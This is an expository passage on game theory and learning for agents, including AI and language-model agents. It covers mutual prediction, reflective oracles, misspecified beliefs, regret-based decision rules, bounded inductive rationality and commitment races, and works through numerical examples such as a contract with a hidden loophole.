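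If both players forecast well, A would match B's side and B would avoid A's, which is impossible, so at least one of them forecasts badly in every round. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extend it to players who care about the future to any degree. They show that in some games, with probability one, some player never learns to predict, even if "learning" allows for occasional bad forecasts. Play also fails to approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

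An outside observer may still find regularities. If both players of matching pennies respond to the other's past frequencies, those frequencies approach the equilibrium ones, even though neither player ever randomizes. A player's beliefs can also be correct on average over all the payoffs its opponent might have, but Foster and Young show that they are still wrong about almost every particular opponent. These errors would matter little to an insurer with thousands of customers, but they matter to A, which has only one contract with one B.

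Both results depend on conflict between the players. In the Stag Hunt, each hunter is happy for the other to predict its choice, and two hunters who expect each other to hunt stag can keep predicting correctly forever.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

If A tries to predict B by running B's program, and B's program runs A's, neither calculation ever finishes. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced an imaginary device that avoids this problem, called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether any given program, run on a given input, will produce a certain output with probability above a number *p*. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly *p*. The query can be about a program that itself uses the oracle, including the program making the query.

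The oracle can avoid contradiction by randomising its answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will show heads with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always show tails, and if it always answered no, the program would always show heads, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program shows heads with probability exactly one half, where a random answer is allowed. The program cannot force a false answer because the oracle's answer is unpredictable.

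Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program with access to one such oracle can carry out, which includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. A weighted mixture of the whole class can serve as a prior and is itself in the class. To find a best response to this mixture, a program can ask the oracle which of two moves is worth more. If they are worth exactly the same, the program follows the oracle's random answer. The best responses are therefore also in the class, so the priors contain a grain of truth.

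Nachbar's result does not apply to the class, which violates the result's condition on randomising strategies. The class contains a strategy that in each round picks the next program from a list of all programs, uses the oracle to find that program's probable move, and makes the opposite move. No deterministic strategy in the class can match its moves in every round. Foster and Young's result does not apply either. Payoffs in this setting must be computable, so chance cannot add arbitrary real numbers to them. The oracle also has some freedom in its answers about programs that never produce an output, and this freedom can make two moves worth exactly the same, a tie that has zero chance in Foster and Young's setting. This is mathematically legitimate, but the difficulty remains for players without an oracle.

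For known games, Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players with this prior repeat a computable game forever, their play eventually becomes arbitrarily similar to an approximate Nash equilibrium. A 2016 version of the work suggested this result but did not fully prove it. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to play heads and tails with nearly equal probability, without being told to randomise.

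If the players do not know the game, ordinary Bayesian players may fail, because a player who thinks an unfamiliar move is too dangerous will never try it and so never learn that it was safe. The theorem for unknown games therefore uses Thompson sampling. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that such a player's strategy is within any given margin of a best response approaches one. This holds even if the players do not know at the start that other players exist.

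These strategies are limit-computable, which is much weaker than computable. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converge on the right value, though the program never indicates how close it has come. For example, to guess whether another program will ever stop, one can start with "no", run that program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no", nobody can tell whether it is final.

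A real agent has to move at a definite time, without knowing by then whether its approximation is any good. It would also have to consider every possible program. Even with unlimited time, the players would all need the same oracle, because two oracles may give different answers where the rules don't determine one. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. So the construction proves that mutual prediction is not contradictory, but A cannot use it to predict B.

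### Agents that predict themselves

In the models so far, A has beliefs about B and the game but treats its own choice as outside the world it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has hypotheses that each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. It predicts its own actions along with its observations and updates on both, so its own choices can be evidence about other agents.

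This matters most when agents are alike, for instance because they are copies of one AI model or have separately arrived at the same solution to a task. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, players A and B might each get 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets −5. If A thinks its choice has nothing to do with B's, defecting is better by at least 2, however likely B is to cooperate. If A instead thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability *s*, whichever choice A makes, cooperating is worth 3*s* − 5(1 − *s*) and defecting is worth 5(1 − *s*). Cooperating is then better if *s* is above 10/13, or about 0.77. With an exact copy, *s* is 1, so A gets 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

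Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether A should reason like this. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while under causal decision theory it considers only what the action causes. A causal theorist would argue that A should defect, because A's choice has no effect on B's and defecting gains A 2 if B cooperates and 5 if B defects. An evidential theorist would reply that an exact copy will not choose differently, so neither player ever defects alone. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is the rational kind for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

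On this basis, the paper defines two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents' choices are optimal given the similarities that actually exist between them. The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents whose hypotheses contain a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, and that under further conditions they also approach an embedded equilibrium. An agent that reaches only the subjective kind could get a much lower payoff. For example, if A always cooperates because it believes *s* to be 0.9, it never sees what B does when A defects, so it may go on believing in a similarity that does not exist. B may cooperate with everyone, in which case A would get a higher payoff by defecting.

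Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth by constructing a prior over all computable universes that gives simpler ones more weight. They use a new device, similar in purpose to the reflective oracle, that makes consistent predictions about universes containing agents that also use it. Under this prior, agents start out expecting others to resemble them to some extent. This is because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since much of the first agent's description also serves for the second. The construction is meant as an ideal standard rather than a program to run. They note that current language-model agents also use a single model to predict both actions and observations.

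If both sides of a negotiation use the same AI model, A can learn something about B by asking what it would do in B's place. Larrouy and Lecouteux's warning about simulation still applies, since the two copies may have different instructions and information.

### Language models as Bayesian players

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies Kalai and Lehrer's approach to AI agents based on language models. These agents do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not directly cover them. Kang assumes that a model reading the record of a game updates its beliefs roughly by Bayes' rule and then acts like a Thompson sampler. The model picks one hypothesis about the opponent at random, weighted by current probability, and plays a best response to it. Kang cites earlier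 studies of language models for both assumptions, though those on Bayesian updating mostly concern stable, repeated settings.

An agent that samples from its beliefs loses little payoff once it is fairly sure of its opponent's strategy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from those beliefs differ. If one strategy has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, this bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

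The main theorem requires that each agent learns to predict the course of play and that its own play eventually becomes nearly optimal given its beliefs. From some point on, play is then arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. "Zero-shot" in the title means that the agents need no special training to reach such play. Kang avoids Nachbar's result by using Thomas Norman's 2022 work, which requires players to predict and respond well only along the path their own choices produce. The theorem excludes games in which learning and optimising still conflict, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

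To show that sampling agents meet the requirements, Kang assumes that each agent considers a finite set of strategies for the other, and that this set includes the other's actual strategy. This grain-of-truth assumption is strong here because the other agent is also sampling hypotheses and changing its plans, so its entire learning procedure has to match a strategy in the set. The theorem shows that imperfect optimisation need not prevent convergence, but not how an agent could obtain such a set.

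The experiments used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against a copy of itself. There were five games, with 20 runs for each game and method:

- Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes
- a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given above
- a game in which two firms decide when to run promotions
- the Samaritan game, in which a helper faces a recipient who may shirk
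- the Lemons game, in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it

Kang compared three methods. In the direct method, the model chose a move with its reasoning switched off. In the predict-then-act method, the model predicted the opponent's next move, then chose its own. In the sampling method, the model picked a label for the opponent's strategy from a list. The agent then simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the best.

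The first test was whether play in rounds 190 to 200 matched some equilibrium. It did in every run except those using the direct method in Lemons. This test is easy to pass, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success. The next test was whether the players were following a particular cooperative plan, such as cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and punishing a defection for three rounds. Kang then repeated this test without telling the players the payoffs, so they had to learn them from noisy results. The table gives the share of late rounds in which play followed the plan.

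| Game | Known payoffs: direct and predict-then-act | Known payoffs: sampling | Unknown payoffs: direct | Unknown payoffs: predict-then-act | Unknown payoffs: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 0% | 99.5% | 5% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 0% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 75% |

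The difference is large, and it fits the theory, since a player who predicts only one move ahead has no reason to give up an immediate gain for later cooperation. But the prompts described the cooperative plan and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it, so Kang describes the result as a test of whether agents can carry out a plan once they have favourable beliefs. It is not evidence that they could have worked out the plan from play, which Zhang and Sarkar's results suggest would be harder. The simulations also contributed to the success, so it should be credited to both the model and the surrounding program.

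### When the true strategy is missing

An agent whose list of hypotheses leaves out the opponent's real strategy has a misspecified model. Its beliefs usually still settle, and Robert Berk showed in 1966 that in the long run they concentrate on the hypotheses that fit the data best, meaning those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, then average over outcomes according to their true probabilities.

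The hypothesis that fits best may not be the one that looks closest to the truth. Suppose B hunts stag on 70% of days, whatever A does, and A considers only 90% and 45%, which it thinks equally likely. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or 0.154, for the 90% hypothesis and 0.127 for the 45% hypothesis. Although 90% is closer to 70%, it gives hare only a 10% chance, so each day on which B hunts hare counts heavily against it. After 300 days with 210 stag hunts, A's odds are about 2,600 to 1 in favour of 45%. A therefore hunts hare, which it values at 1.45 against 1.35 for stag, when hare is actually worth 1.7 and stag 2.1. More evidence has made A almost certain of a false hypothesis and led it to the wrong choice.

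In many games, what an agent observes also depends on what it does, so its beliefs and behaviour have to stabilise together. In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo gave the standard definition of this stable state, which they called a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Each player responds optimally to the hypotheses on its list that best fit the data produced by everyone's behaviour.

In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, revised 2025), He and Libgober ask whether people with wrong models would do worse than people with correct ones and so die out. In their example, two firms choose how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, and each firm knows how much the other produces. One firm knows how steeply the price falls. The other is wrong about the steepness and uses market prices to estimate what the price would be at zero output.

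Suppose the price exceeds the cost of production by 12 minus total output, on average. Two firms with correct models each produce 4 and earn 16. Now suppose one firm believes that each extra unit lowers the price by ½ instead of 1. In equilibrium it produces 6, and the correctly informed firm does best to produce 3. The price is then 3 above cost, so the mistaken firm earns 18 and the other earns 9. The mistake raises the firm's profit because it leads the firm to produce more, and its rival, knowing this, produces less. The opposite mistake lowers profit. A firm that thought each unit lowered the price by 2 would produce 2.4 and earn about 11.5.

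The advantage depends on the rival recognising whom it faces. He and Libgober note that in a single unchanging game where players correctly predict each other's strategies but cannot tell the two types apart, those with the correct model would never earn less than those with the wrong one. A wrong model can also do badly when few people hold it and well when many do, because the beliefs people form depend on whom they meet. He and Libgober apply the same method to Jehiel's players who remember only averages, and find that such players can establish themselves in a population of correctly informed players and persist alongside them.

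An agent can sometimes detect that its model is misspecified by checking how well the hypothesis it considers most likely fits the data. In the Stag Hunt example, the 45% hypothesis predicts 135 stag hunts in 300 days, give or take about 9, so the actual 210 should make A doubt its whole list. The mistaken firm can't detect its error this way, because its model predicts the average price correctly. It estimates that the price would be 7.5 above cost at zero output and expects each unit produced to lower the price by ½, so at a total output of 9 it expects a price 3 above cost, which is exactly the average it sees. It would discover the error if it varied its output and watched the price, but it believes that 6 is already the best amount to produce.

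## Choosing well without a complete probability distribution

If an agent's hypotheses don't include the truth, the agent can become increasingly certain of a false one. Some decision rules reduce this danger because they don't require a probability for each of the opponent's strategies. Some of these rules need only the possible payoffs, so an agent can apply them to a single decision. With others, the agent compares ways of choosing by their payoffs so far, which takes many encounters.

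### The worst case and the largest regret

Under maximin, the agent chooses the option whose worst possible payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, which Niehans and Savage proposed independently around 1950, the agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret against a given strategy is the best payoff available against that strategy minus the option's own payoff. The table applies both rules to the contract once A has thought of Loophole, with regrets in brackets.

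| | Fair | Tough | Loophole | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 10 (0) | 4 (1) | −20 (23) | −20 | 23 |
| **Guard** | 5 (5) | 5 (0) | 3 (0) | 3 | 5 |

Under both rules A chooses Guard, and it does not have to estimate how likely Loophole is. But A does have to include the Loophole column. Without it, the largest regret is 1 for signing and 5 for guarding, so A would choose Sign under minimax regret. Under maximin A would still choose Guard, but only because the lowest payoff from guarding is 5, while signing earns 4 against Tough. If the safeguards had reduced A's payoff by another 1.1, A would choose Sign under maximin too.

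A can fill in the column without thinking of Loophole if it knows the range of possible outcomes, for example that it cannot lose more than the 20 it pays on signing. Both rules can make A too cautious, because neither takes into account how unlikely the bad outcome is. If 2% of parties like B use Loophole, guarding costs A about 2.1 per contract on average. Under either rule, A would still guard if only one party in a million used it.

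Maximin can also give up a large possible gain to raise the worst payoff slightly. Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, give an example. With one choice of numbers, the first option pays 0, 100 or 49.5, depending on which of three situations obtains, and the second pays 0.01, 1 or 50. Maximin chooses the second option because its worst payoff is 0.01 rather than 0. Minimax regret chooses the first, which is never more than 0.5 worse than the second.

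*Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) discusses a game in which the two rules differ even more. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage and asks each to name an amount from $2 to $100. If they name the same amount, both get it. Otherwise both get the lower amount, with $2 added for the traveller who named it and $2 deducted for the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask for $2, which is also the maximin choice, since any higher request could earn nothing. Minimax regret selects the requests from $96 to $100, for which the largest possible regret is $3. If each traveller assumes that the other will stay in that range, applying the rule again selects $97.

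When members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies for this game, 33 of the 45 who named a single amount asked for $95 or more. Asking for $97 did best against the whole field, averaging $85.09, and asking for $2 did worst, averaging $3.92. The result depends on the penalty being small; if it is $50 or more, minimax regret also recommends asking for $2.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent would never choose can change its choice between two others. Suppose A could also place a huge order, worth 30 if B plays Fair, −50 if B plays Tough and −100 if B uses Loophole. Guarding now has a regret of 25 against Fair, while the largest regret of signing is still 23, so the rule switches from Guard to Sign even though A has learned nothing about B. Renou and Schlag are not troubled by this kind of reversal, since experiments suggest that people's choices also depend on what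 else is on offer. That evidence supports using the rule to describe how people choose, but it gives A only a weak reason to follow it.

A less cautious rule gives weight *w* to an option's best payoff and 1 − *w* to its worst. A would sign if *w* were above 0.82. In *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, Lee and Walrand (2009) let the players choose this weight strategically. In their example, two firms do not know each other's costs, but each knows whether the other is an optimist. An optimist expects its rival to produce little, so it produces more, and the rival responds by producing less. If costs are low enough, each firm does better as an optimist, whatever the other firm's attitude. But two optimists earn less than two pessimists, so the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

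### Complete uncertainty about part of the belief

An agent can apply these rules and keep using what it knows. Renou and Schlag also consider a player who trusts a particular belief with probability 1 − *ε* and is completely uncertain with probability *ε*. If A applies this to its belief of 0.6 for Fair and 0.4 for Tough, the largest expected regret is 0.4 + 22.6*ε* for signing and 3 + 2*ε* for guarding, so A should guard when *ε* is above 0.126.

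If A instead uses maximin for the uncertain part, the threshold is 0.10, the same as the break-even probability for a catch-all with Loophole's payoffs. An agent that gives its catch-all the worst payoffs it can imagine is therefore already using a worst-case rule for that part of its belief. The regret threshold is higher because the uncertain part might turn out to be Fair, in which case guarding would be a mistake. With this approach, A can deal with the payoffs of an unforeseen strategy if it knows their range, but it still needs a source for *ε*, such as its record of past surprises.

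### A prior that comes from regret

*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) derives probabilities from regret. Its games involve a fact about which no player has any information. In an "Extended Equilibrium", each player has a prior over this fact that maximises their own expected regret, and a strategy that maximises their expected payoff given that prior.

In the main example, one general attacks through the hills or the valley, and another defends one route. In calm weather, the attacker wins by taking the undefended route. A storm destroys any army that attacks through the hills but makes no difference in the valley. The game has a unique equilibrium.

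| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the hills | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Probability assigned to a storm | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Expected chance of winning | 0.59 | 0.29 |

One of the generals must win, but their expected chances of winning add up to only 0.88. Konczer calls the missing 0.12 a "perceived price of uncertainty". No prior shared by both generals would produce these strategies.

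Konczer proves that every finite game of this kind has an Extended Equilibrium, using the same sort of fixed-point argument as Nash. Konczer also proves that a player's prior can assign probability 1 to a single state only if some action is best for that player in every state. The prior can still assign a state probability 0, as happens in the contract example. If A treats B's strategy as the unknown fact, A signs with probability 5/28, or about 0.18, and its prior is 0.82 for Fair, 0 for Tough and 0.18 for Loophole. Before A thought of Loophole, the same calculation would have given a signing probability of 5/6.

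This prior summarises which uncertainties matter most to A's choice and does not forecast what B will do. If A's loss from Loophole were 100 instead of 20, Loophole's probability would fall from 0.18 to 0.05, although nothing about B had changed. It would therefore be a mistake to use the prior for anything other than A's choice, such as pricing insurance against Loophole. The method also ignores what B wants. It may suit an agent that has no information, but A has a record of 50 parties and some idea of B's payoffs.

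### Learning to have no regret

If A meets such choices repeatedly, it can measure regret over the whole series. Let *a*ₜ be A's choice in round *t*, *b*ₜ the opponent's move and *u* A's payoff. After *T* rounds, A's regret is:

*R* = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

A's regret, *R*, over *T* rounds is what A would have earned by playing the best single option in every round, minus what A did earn. An algorithm is no-regret if *R*/*T* goes to zero or below as *T* grows, whatever the opponent does.

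The best-known example is Hedge, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(*η* × the option's total past payoff). This is the quantal response formula with past totals in place of expected payoffs. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that with *K* options, and payoffs that vary by at most 1, the expected regret is at most √(2*T* ln *K*) if the agent knows *T* and sets *η* accordingly. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a version in which *η* falls over time and the bound is √(*T* ln *K*) for every *T*. No algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than this.

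The guarantee holds for any opponent. A needs a list of its own options and a limit on the payoffs, but not a list of B's strategies. If B uses a strategy A has never thought of, A just records the result.

This approach needs many rounds to work well. In the contract, A's choice can make a difference of up to 23, so the bound is 23√(*T* ln 2). After 50 contracts, A could still have earned up to 2.7 less per contract than the better option would have. The bound falls below 1 per contract only after about 370 contracts. A must also find out what the other option would have paid, and if it guards, it may never learn that B was planning to use Loophole. Some algorithms use only the payoffs received, but they generally need more rounds.

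A can have almost no regret and still be cheated many times. Suppose B plays Fair in 50 contracts and then switches to Loophole. By the time B switches, signing has earned 250 more than guarding would have, so an agent that chooses by past totals, as Hedge roughly does, signs another 11 times and loses 220. It ends with 280, compared with 283 from guarding throughout, so its regret is only 3.

Some opponents can exploit Hedge more severely. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, describe an earlier result that a seller who changes tactics over a series of auctions can leave a bidder using such an algorithm with no net gain. They also show that, in some games, another algorithm does at least as well as Hedge against every opponent and much better against some. No algorithm has this advantage over one with no *swap* regret. Swap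 regret measures how much better the agent would have done by switching from a particular option to another in every round where it chose that option. If the agent keeps this low, an opponent can gain little by changing tactics over time.

### When the opponent would have reacted

The regret formula changes the agent's moves while holding the opponent's fixed. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather prediction, where this assumption makes sense, with the stock market, where other traders react to the agent's moves.

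The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section shows the problem. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying A's previous move. If A cooperates for 100 rounds, it earns 300. Defecting against the same 100 moves by B would have earned 500, so A's regret is 200. But if A had defected in every round, B would have stopped cooperating after the first, and A would have earned only 5, with a regret of zero.

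Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret evaluates an alternative series of moves as if the opponent were still reacting to the original one. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent's payoff with what another policy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that policy. If the comparison is with always cooperating or always defecting, A's policy regret in the example is 0 for cooperating and 295 for defecting.

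No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Any algorithm A uses must make some first move with positive probability. An opponent could give A the worst possible payoff forever after that move, and the best possible payoff forever after any other. A could not have known this in advance and cannot undo it later. Its ordinary regret would be zero, because its later choices make no difference.

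An agent can achieve low policy regret if its opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent moves. Arora and colleagues have the agent repeat each choice for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, so that it mostly sees the opponent's settled reaction to that choice. Policy regret then grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the average regret per round takes about eight times as many rounds, versus four times for ordinary regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes a limited memory.

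These results compare the agent with a fixed choice or policy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) allows comparisons with strategies that respond to the opponent and change over time. Under this comparison, two tit-for-tat players have low regret, and in the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma they earn 0.6 per round instead of the 0.2 from mutual defection. The guarantees still require limits on both sides' memories and on how much the comparison strategy changes. An opponent who never forgives violates these limits, and one who waits years for a large contract may also violate them.

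### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Regret requires an answer to the question of what would have happened otherwise. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give a standard of rationality that uses only the rewards an agent actually receives. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, typically all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

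- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must test the hypothesis infinitely often by following its recommendation, and the total shortfall of the rewards from the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose A receives a new draft every day. One hypothesis always recommends Guard and promises 3. Guarding always yields at least 3, so the promise is always met and A can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times. A's estimates are therefore at least 3 from some point on, and by the first condition so is its average reward. Another hypothesis recommends Sign and promises 7.6. If 15% of the parties use Loophole, signing yields only about 3.5 on average, so the total shortfall keeps growing and A may reject the hypothesis. A third hypothesis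 recommends guarding only when the draft releases money before delivery, and promises 6. If that promise is met, A must eventually earn at least 6 on average.

None of these hypotheses predicts what B will do, so A can benefit from the third without having thought of Loophole. But at least one hypothesis in the set must identify the right feature of the draft.

The standard also works where ordinary expected-payoff reasoning contradicts itself. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain payoff of ½ and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the ½ and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would take the ½ would prefer the other option, and vice versa. Under the two conditions, the agent learns to take the ½ almost always, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a payoff of ½ is always right.

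Minimising regret is a worse guide when the environment predicts the agent in this way. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, one option pays ¼ + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the other pays *p*/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first option gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always chooses the second gets 0.25 and has no regret. A causal decision theorist might still defend choosing the second, since it pays at least as much whatever the prediction is.

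Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent earns. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance, so it can bid again later. The allowances shrink over time, which keeps the agent's overestimates small on average.

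The guarantees apply only in the limit, and getting close to it can take a very large number of rounds. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*, on a scale where the highest reward is 1. The second hypothesis would need 31 rounds to save enough from its allowance alone to bid 1, the third would need 4,550 and the fourth about 5 million. Other schemes are faster, but none guarantees a number of rounds that is enough for every problem.

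### What two such agents can learn to do

When two of these agents play the same game repeatedly, each eventually earns at least its maximin payoff on average. Oesterheld and colleagues' folk theorem shows that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two such agents that settle into a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the maximin payoff is 0, so the agents can settle into cooperating for nearly 3 each, whereas no-regret learners always end up defecting. In the proof, both agents estimate a payoff of, say, 2 and nearly always cooperate. In occasional test rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that predict more than 2 while the other defects. An agent testing the hypothesis that defecting yields 5 therefore gets 0, and the hypothesis's record gets steadily worse.

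Agents can therefore learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. But in the proof, the two agents are designed together and use shared random signals to decide when to test and when to punish. The proof does not show that agents designed separately would cooperate, and an agent trying to predict its opponent learns only that the opponent will not accept less than its maximin payoff.

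### One contract or several hundred

The long-run guarantees are almost useless to an agent with only one contract to sign. Hedge's first choice between two options gives each an equal probability. An agent could sign a thousand bad contracts and still meet Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, which permits any finite number of mistakes. The guarantees also assume that the agent can keep signing contracts, so A's average over the next 370 is irrelevant if one Loophole would bankrupt it.

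For a single contract, A has to choose between a one-shot rule and a prior with a catch-all. The prior gives the highest expected payoff if its probabilities are right but guarantees nothing if they are wrong. Maximin guarantees at least 3, provided A has the range of payoffs right. Under both versions of partial uncertainty, A would sign with the estimate of 0.06 from its record and guard with an estimate of 0.15. The versions disagree only between 0.10 and 0.126, so A's main decision is whether to trust its record. The record is useful if B resembles the previous 50 parties, but the worst case is a better guide if B is a new kind of opponent or A could not survive the loss.

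In a long series, an agent can either make stronger assumptions or play more rounds. A could get a usable estimate of the catch-all from 50 encounters only by assuming that the parties were alike. Hedge works without that assumption, but its bound after 50 contracts is 2.7 per contract, which is larger than the 2.6 by which A originally thought signing was better than guarding.

An agent can also combine a prior with a no-regret guarantee. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) consider an agent that has a prior over its opponent's possible payoffs and commits to a learning algorithm. The opponent then exploits that algorithm as well as it can. They show how to compute the no-regret algorithm with the highest expected payoff under the prior. In effect, the agent offers each type of opponent a pattern of play, and switches to an algorithm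 with no swap regret if the opponent departs from that pattern. If the prior omits the opponent's real payoffs, the agent loses the benefit of planning for them but keeps the no-regret guarantee.

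## Committing before all possibilities have been conceived

In most of the examples so far, an agent that notices a missing possibility in time can still act on it. If A reads clause 14 before signing, it can pay for the safeguards. But if A has publicly bound itself to sign whatever draft B sends, perhaps to win the deal from a slower competitor, reading the clause doesn't help. Whatever an agent overlooked when it made a commitment continues to affect its later choices, and in some games agents are under strong pressure to commit early.

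### The race to commit

The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or drive straight on ("dare"). The table uses the payoffs in Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
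| **Dare** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve, for −1, or crash, for −10. Suppose a driver who waits can expect the other to do this, so that waiting yields −1. Committing now yields 1 if the other has not yet committed, and −10 if the other has already committed unseen. Committing is then better if the probability of an unseen commitment is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Both drivers can make this calculation, accept the risk, and crash.

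In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get into commitment races whenever they bargain. They make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats. The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so the winner need not be the first to commit in time. An agent can therefore lose by thinking too long about its opponent, because it may work out what the opponent has committed to and conclude that its best reply is to give in. This gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much.

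Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but have different ideas of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each, while the other rule gives A 67 and B 33. If A has committed to getting 67 and B to getting 50, they will fight, although each is asking only for what it thinks is fair. Either might have avoided this by considering that the other could use a different rule, but an agent that commits hastily tends to overlook such possibilities.

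An agent can try to make early commitments unprofitable for others. Suppose one driver will answer a dare with another dare slightly more than one time in eleven, and the other driver knows this. Daring then gives the other driver an average payoff slightly below 0, which is no better than both swerving. If the other driver dares anyway, the policy lowers the first driver's average payoff from −1 to about −1.8. It also requires the first driver to risk a crash after the dare, when swerving would be better.

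Transparency could help, because a country that monitors another closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, as Clifton notes. But it could also do harm, because a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

### Holding to the earlier plan

An agent makes an updateless commitment if it sticks to the plan that looked best given its earlier beliefs, whatever it learns later. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) discusses a standard example called counterfactual mugging. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails.

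Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, so an agent that acts on its current beliefs refuses, and would therefore have received nothing on heads. An updateless agent pays because it still follows the policy that was best before the toss.

Updateless agents have a similar advantage in Chicken when others can predict them. If a driver will dare even after seeing the other driver dare, an opponent who knows this policy will swerve. But the driver has to choose the policy at the start, using the possibilities it can think of then.

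### An opponent of an unknown kind

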